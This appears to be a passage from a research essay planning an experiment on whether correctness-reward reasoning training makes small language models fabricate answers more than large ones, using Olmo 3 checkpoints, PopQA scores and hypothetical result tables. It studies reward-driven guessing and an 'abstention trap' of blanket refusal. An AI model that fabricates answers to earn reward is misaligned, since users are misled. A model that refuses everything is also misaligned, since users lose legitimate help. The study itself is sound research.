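If we treat the samples as independent, the standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times that of a single rate, or about 1.1 points. The interaction is a difference between two such differences, so it involves four models and its standard error is twice that of a single rate, or about 1.5 points. An interaction would have to be around 3 points to be distinguishable from chance, and a little over 4 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But all the models answer the same questions and tend to do worse on the same ones, so comparing them question by question should be somewhat more precise.

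Sorting the questions by frequency makes the estimate of the interaction less precise. With five equal groups of about 865 questions each, the standard error within each group rises from 1.5 to 3.4 points. Bringing it back to 1.5 points in every group would take about 21,600 questions in total. Invented names are easier to supply, and with 20,000 of them the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

Adding more questions doesn't reduce the error from randomness in training. If runs of the same recipe typically produced guess rates 2 points above or below their average, this would add an error of 4 points to the interaction, far more than the questions add. Three runs per model would cut that error to 2.3 points. With a fixed budget, repeating the training would make more sense than writing another 10,000 questions.

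### Three invented outcomes

The table gives hypothetical results for three cases. In each, the small model gets 20% of the questions right and the large one 40%, whatever their training.

| Case | Size | Guess rate: chat | Guess rate: correctness reward | Guess rate: penalty | Error rate: chat | Error rate: correctness reward | Error rate: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | Small | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
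| Size alone | Large | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Reward alone changes guessing | Small | 50% | 90% | 20% | 40% | 72% | 16% |
| Reward alone changes guessing | Large | 50% | 90% | 20% | 30% | 54% | 12% |
| Size and reward interact | Small | 50% | 95% | 20% | 40% | 76% | 16% |
| Size and reward interact | Large | 50% | 65% | 20% | 30% | 39% | 12% |

If size alone matters, training makes no difference, and the small model makes more errors only because it knows less. (If small size also made a model worse at telling what it knows, its guess rate would be higher than the large model's in all three columns.)

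Error rates are misleading when the reward alone changes guessing. The correctness reward raises the guess rate by 40 points in both models, but it raises the error rate by 32 points in the small model and 24 in the large one, because there are more questions the small model can't answer. The 8-point difference is more than five standard errors, so it could be mistaken for strong evidence that reasoning training harms small models more. Researchers therefore have to look for the interaction in the guess rate or in the results for invented names.

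In the interacting case, the guess rate rises by 45 points in the small model and 15 in the large one. The two correctness-reward models then differ by 37 points in error rate. Splitting that gap as before gives 16 points for knowledge and 21 for guessing.

If OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with a correctness reward, comparing them covers only the correctness-reward column. In the first two cases, the small and large models in that column guess at the same rate, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning training raised that rate.

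The penalty column also tests whether the reward causes the guessing. If both kinds of reasoning model guessed on 90% of the questions they missed, the cause would have to be something they share, such as the worked-out solutions, rather than the reward.

Real results would be harder to interpret, partly because a guess rate can't exceed 100%. GPT-4o-mini, with no reasoning training, had a guess rate of 99% on SimpleQA, which leaves almost no room for reasoning training to raise it. Suppose training multiplies the odds of guessing by nine. A model that starts at 50% goes to 90%, but one that starts at 90% goes only to 98.8%. If small models start higher, training would seem to affect them less. The researchers should choose a prompt that leaves both chat models near 50%, and compare the changes in odds as well as in percentage points.

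### What Olmo 3 offers

Olmo 3 is the obvious place to start, because its developers released the training text, the code and the intermediate models at both 7B and 32B. The *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists a reasoning branch (Think) and a chat branch (Instruct) at each size, with models from successive training stages in both. The earlier OLMo 2 models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), come in 7B, 13B and 32B sizes. They are less suitable for comparing sizes because the 7B model was trained on about 4 trillion word pieces in its main stage of pre-training and the 32B model on 6.5 trillion.

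Ettinger and colleagues report accuracy on PopQA after each stage of post-training.

| Branch | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 20.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| 32B Think | 33.1% | 37.0% | 31.9% |
| 7B Instruct | 16.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| 32B Instruct | 23.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

The larger model is more accurate at every stage, as expected. More surprisingly, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points during reinforcement learning in all four branches. Repeating the test on the same model typically changes the score by less than 0.2 points, so randomness in the test doesn't explain the falls. If the main effect had been more guessing, accuracy should have stayed level or risen slightly through lucky guesses. The models must have recalled fewer facts or abstained more, but we can't tell which from the published scores.

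Becker and colleagues partly answer the question for the 7B Instruct branch. They asked the model from each stage for biographies of the same 500 people.

| 7B Instruct model | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported, in the biographies it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9 | 30.7% |
| After preference tuning | 200 | 45.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 51.8% |

Nearly all the increase in refusals came with preference tuning, which is a good reason to hold that stage constant. Reinforcement learning then raised refusals slightly, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with mostly correctness-based rewards always encourages guessing, at least in a 7B chat model. However, while mathematics answers earned 1 or 0, another model scored the chat replies for quality, and honest refusals might have scored well.

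The same results show the risk of relying on a single score. The final model scored 72.4% on FActScore, which treats a refusal as a perfect biography, but only about half the claims it made were supported.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also tests each training stage separately, in a 7B and an 8B family, and reports that models became more certain of the first word of their replies at each stage. It tests only one size in each family. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has nearly the right design, since it tests both Olmo 3 branches at both sizes, but it measures whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour help to predict that behaviour, rather than fabrication.

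### The missing models

The two final Think models are reasonable stand-ins for the correctness-reward models, although a judge also scored their chat replies. The Instruct models are poor stand-ins for chat models without reasoning training. Their developers started them from the fine-tuned Think models because this improved their scores, and later gave them reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The two branches also learned from different teachers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the Think examples, while the sources for Instruct included several GPT models.

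Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added worked-out reasoning to the last part of base training, so chat models with no reasoning training would have to start from the checkpoints saved before that. The release also includes 7B models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, but they have no 32B counterparts and no chat training whose effects could be undone.

None of the released branches uses a reward that penalizes errors more than abstentions. The clean chat model and the penalty model are therefore missing at both sizes, which is four of the six models.

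Outside researchers could train at least the small models. *WildTrace* (2026) describes fine-tuning, preference tuning and 450 steps of reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 7B with the released data, to study a different question. Ettinger and colleagues say they can complete the 7B reasoning model's reinforcement learning in seven days on five machines. With eight processors per machine and their price of $2 per processor-hour, that costs about $13,000. The 32B run used 28 machines, so most university groups could not repeat it three times for each reward.

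Training the penalty models may also take several attempts. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early in training that declining is safe and soon declines everything. Such a model would have a guess rate of zero, but it would not show whether a usable small model can avoid fabrication.

Some of the work needs no new training, because the models saved before and after reinforcement learning in the Think branch already exist at both sizes. Researchers could give all four the same questions and invented names, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. This would give a first estimate of whether reinforcement learning increases guessing more in the small model. The estimate would be rough, because the developers chose the training problems by removing those the 7B model solved easily, then reused the selection for the 32B model.

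Comparing two versions of the 32B Think model would also test how much the amount of reinforcement learning matters. Ettinger and colleagues continued the model's run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released both versions. PopQA accuracy fell from 31.9% to 30.9%. If Chowdhury's suspicion about reinforcement learning is right, the longer run should have turned some abstentions into wrong answers. Anyone who can run a 32B model could check this.
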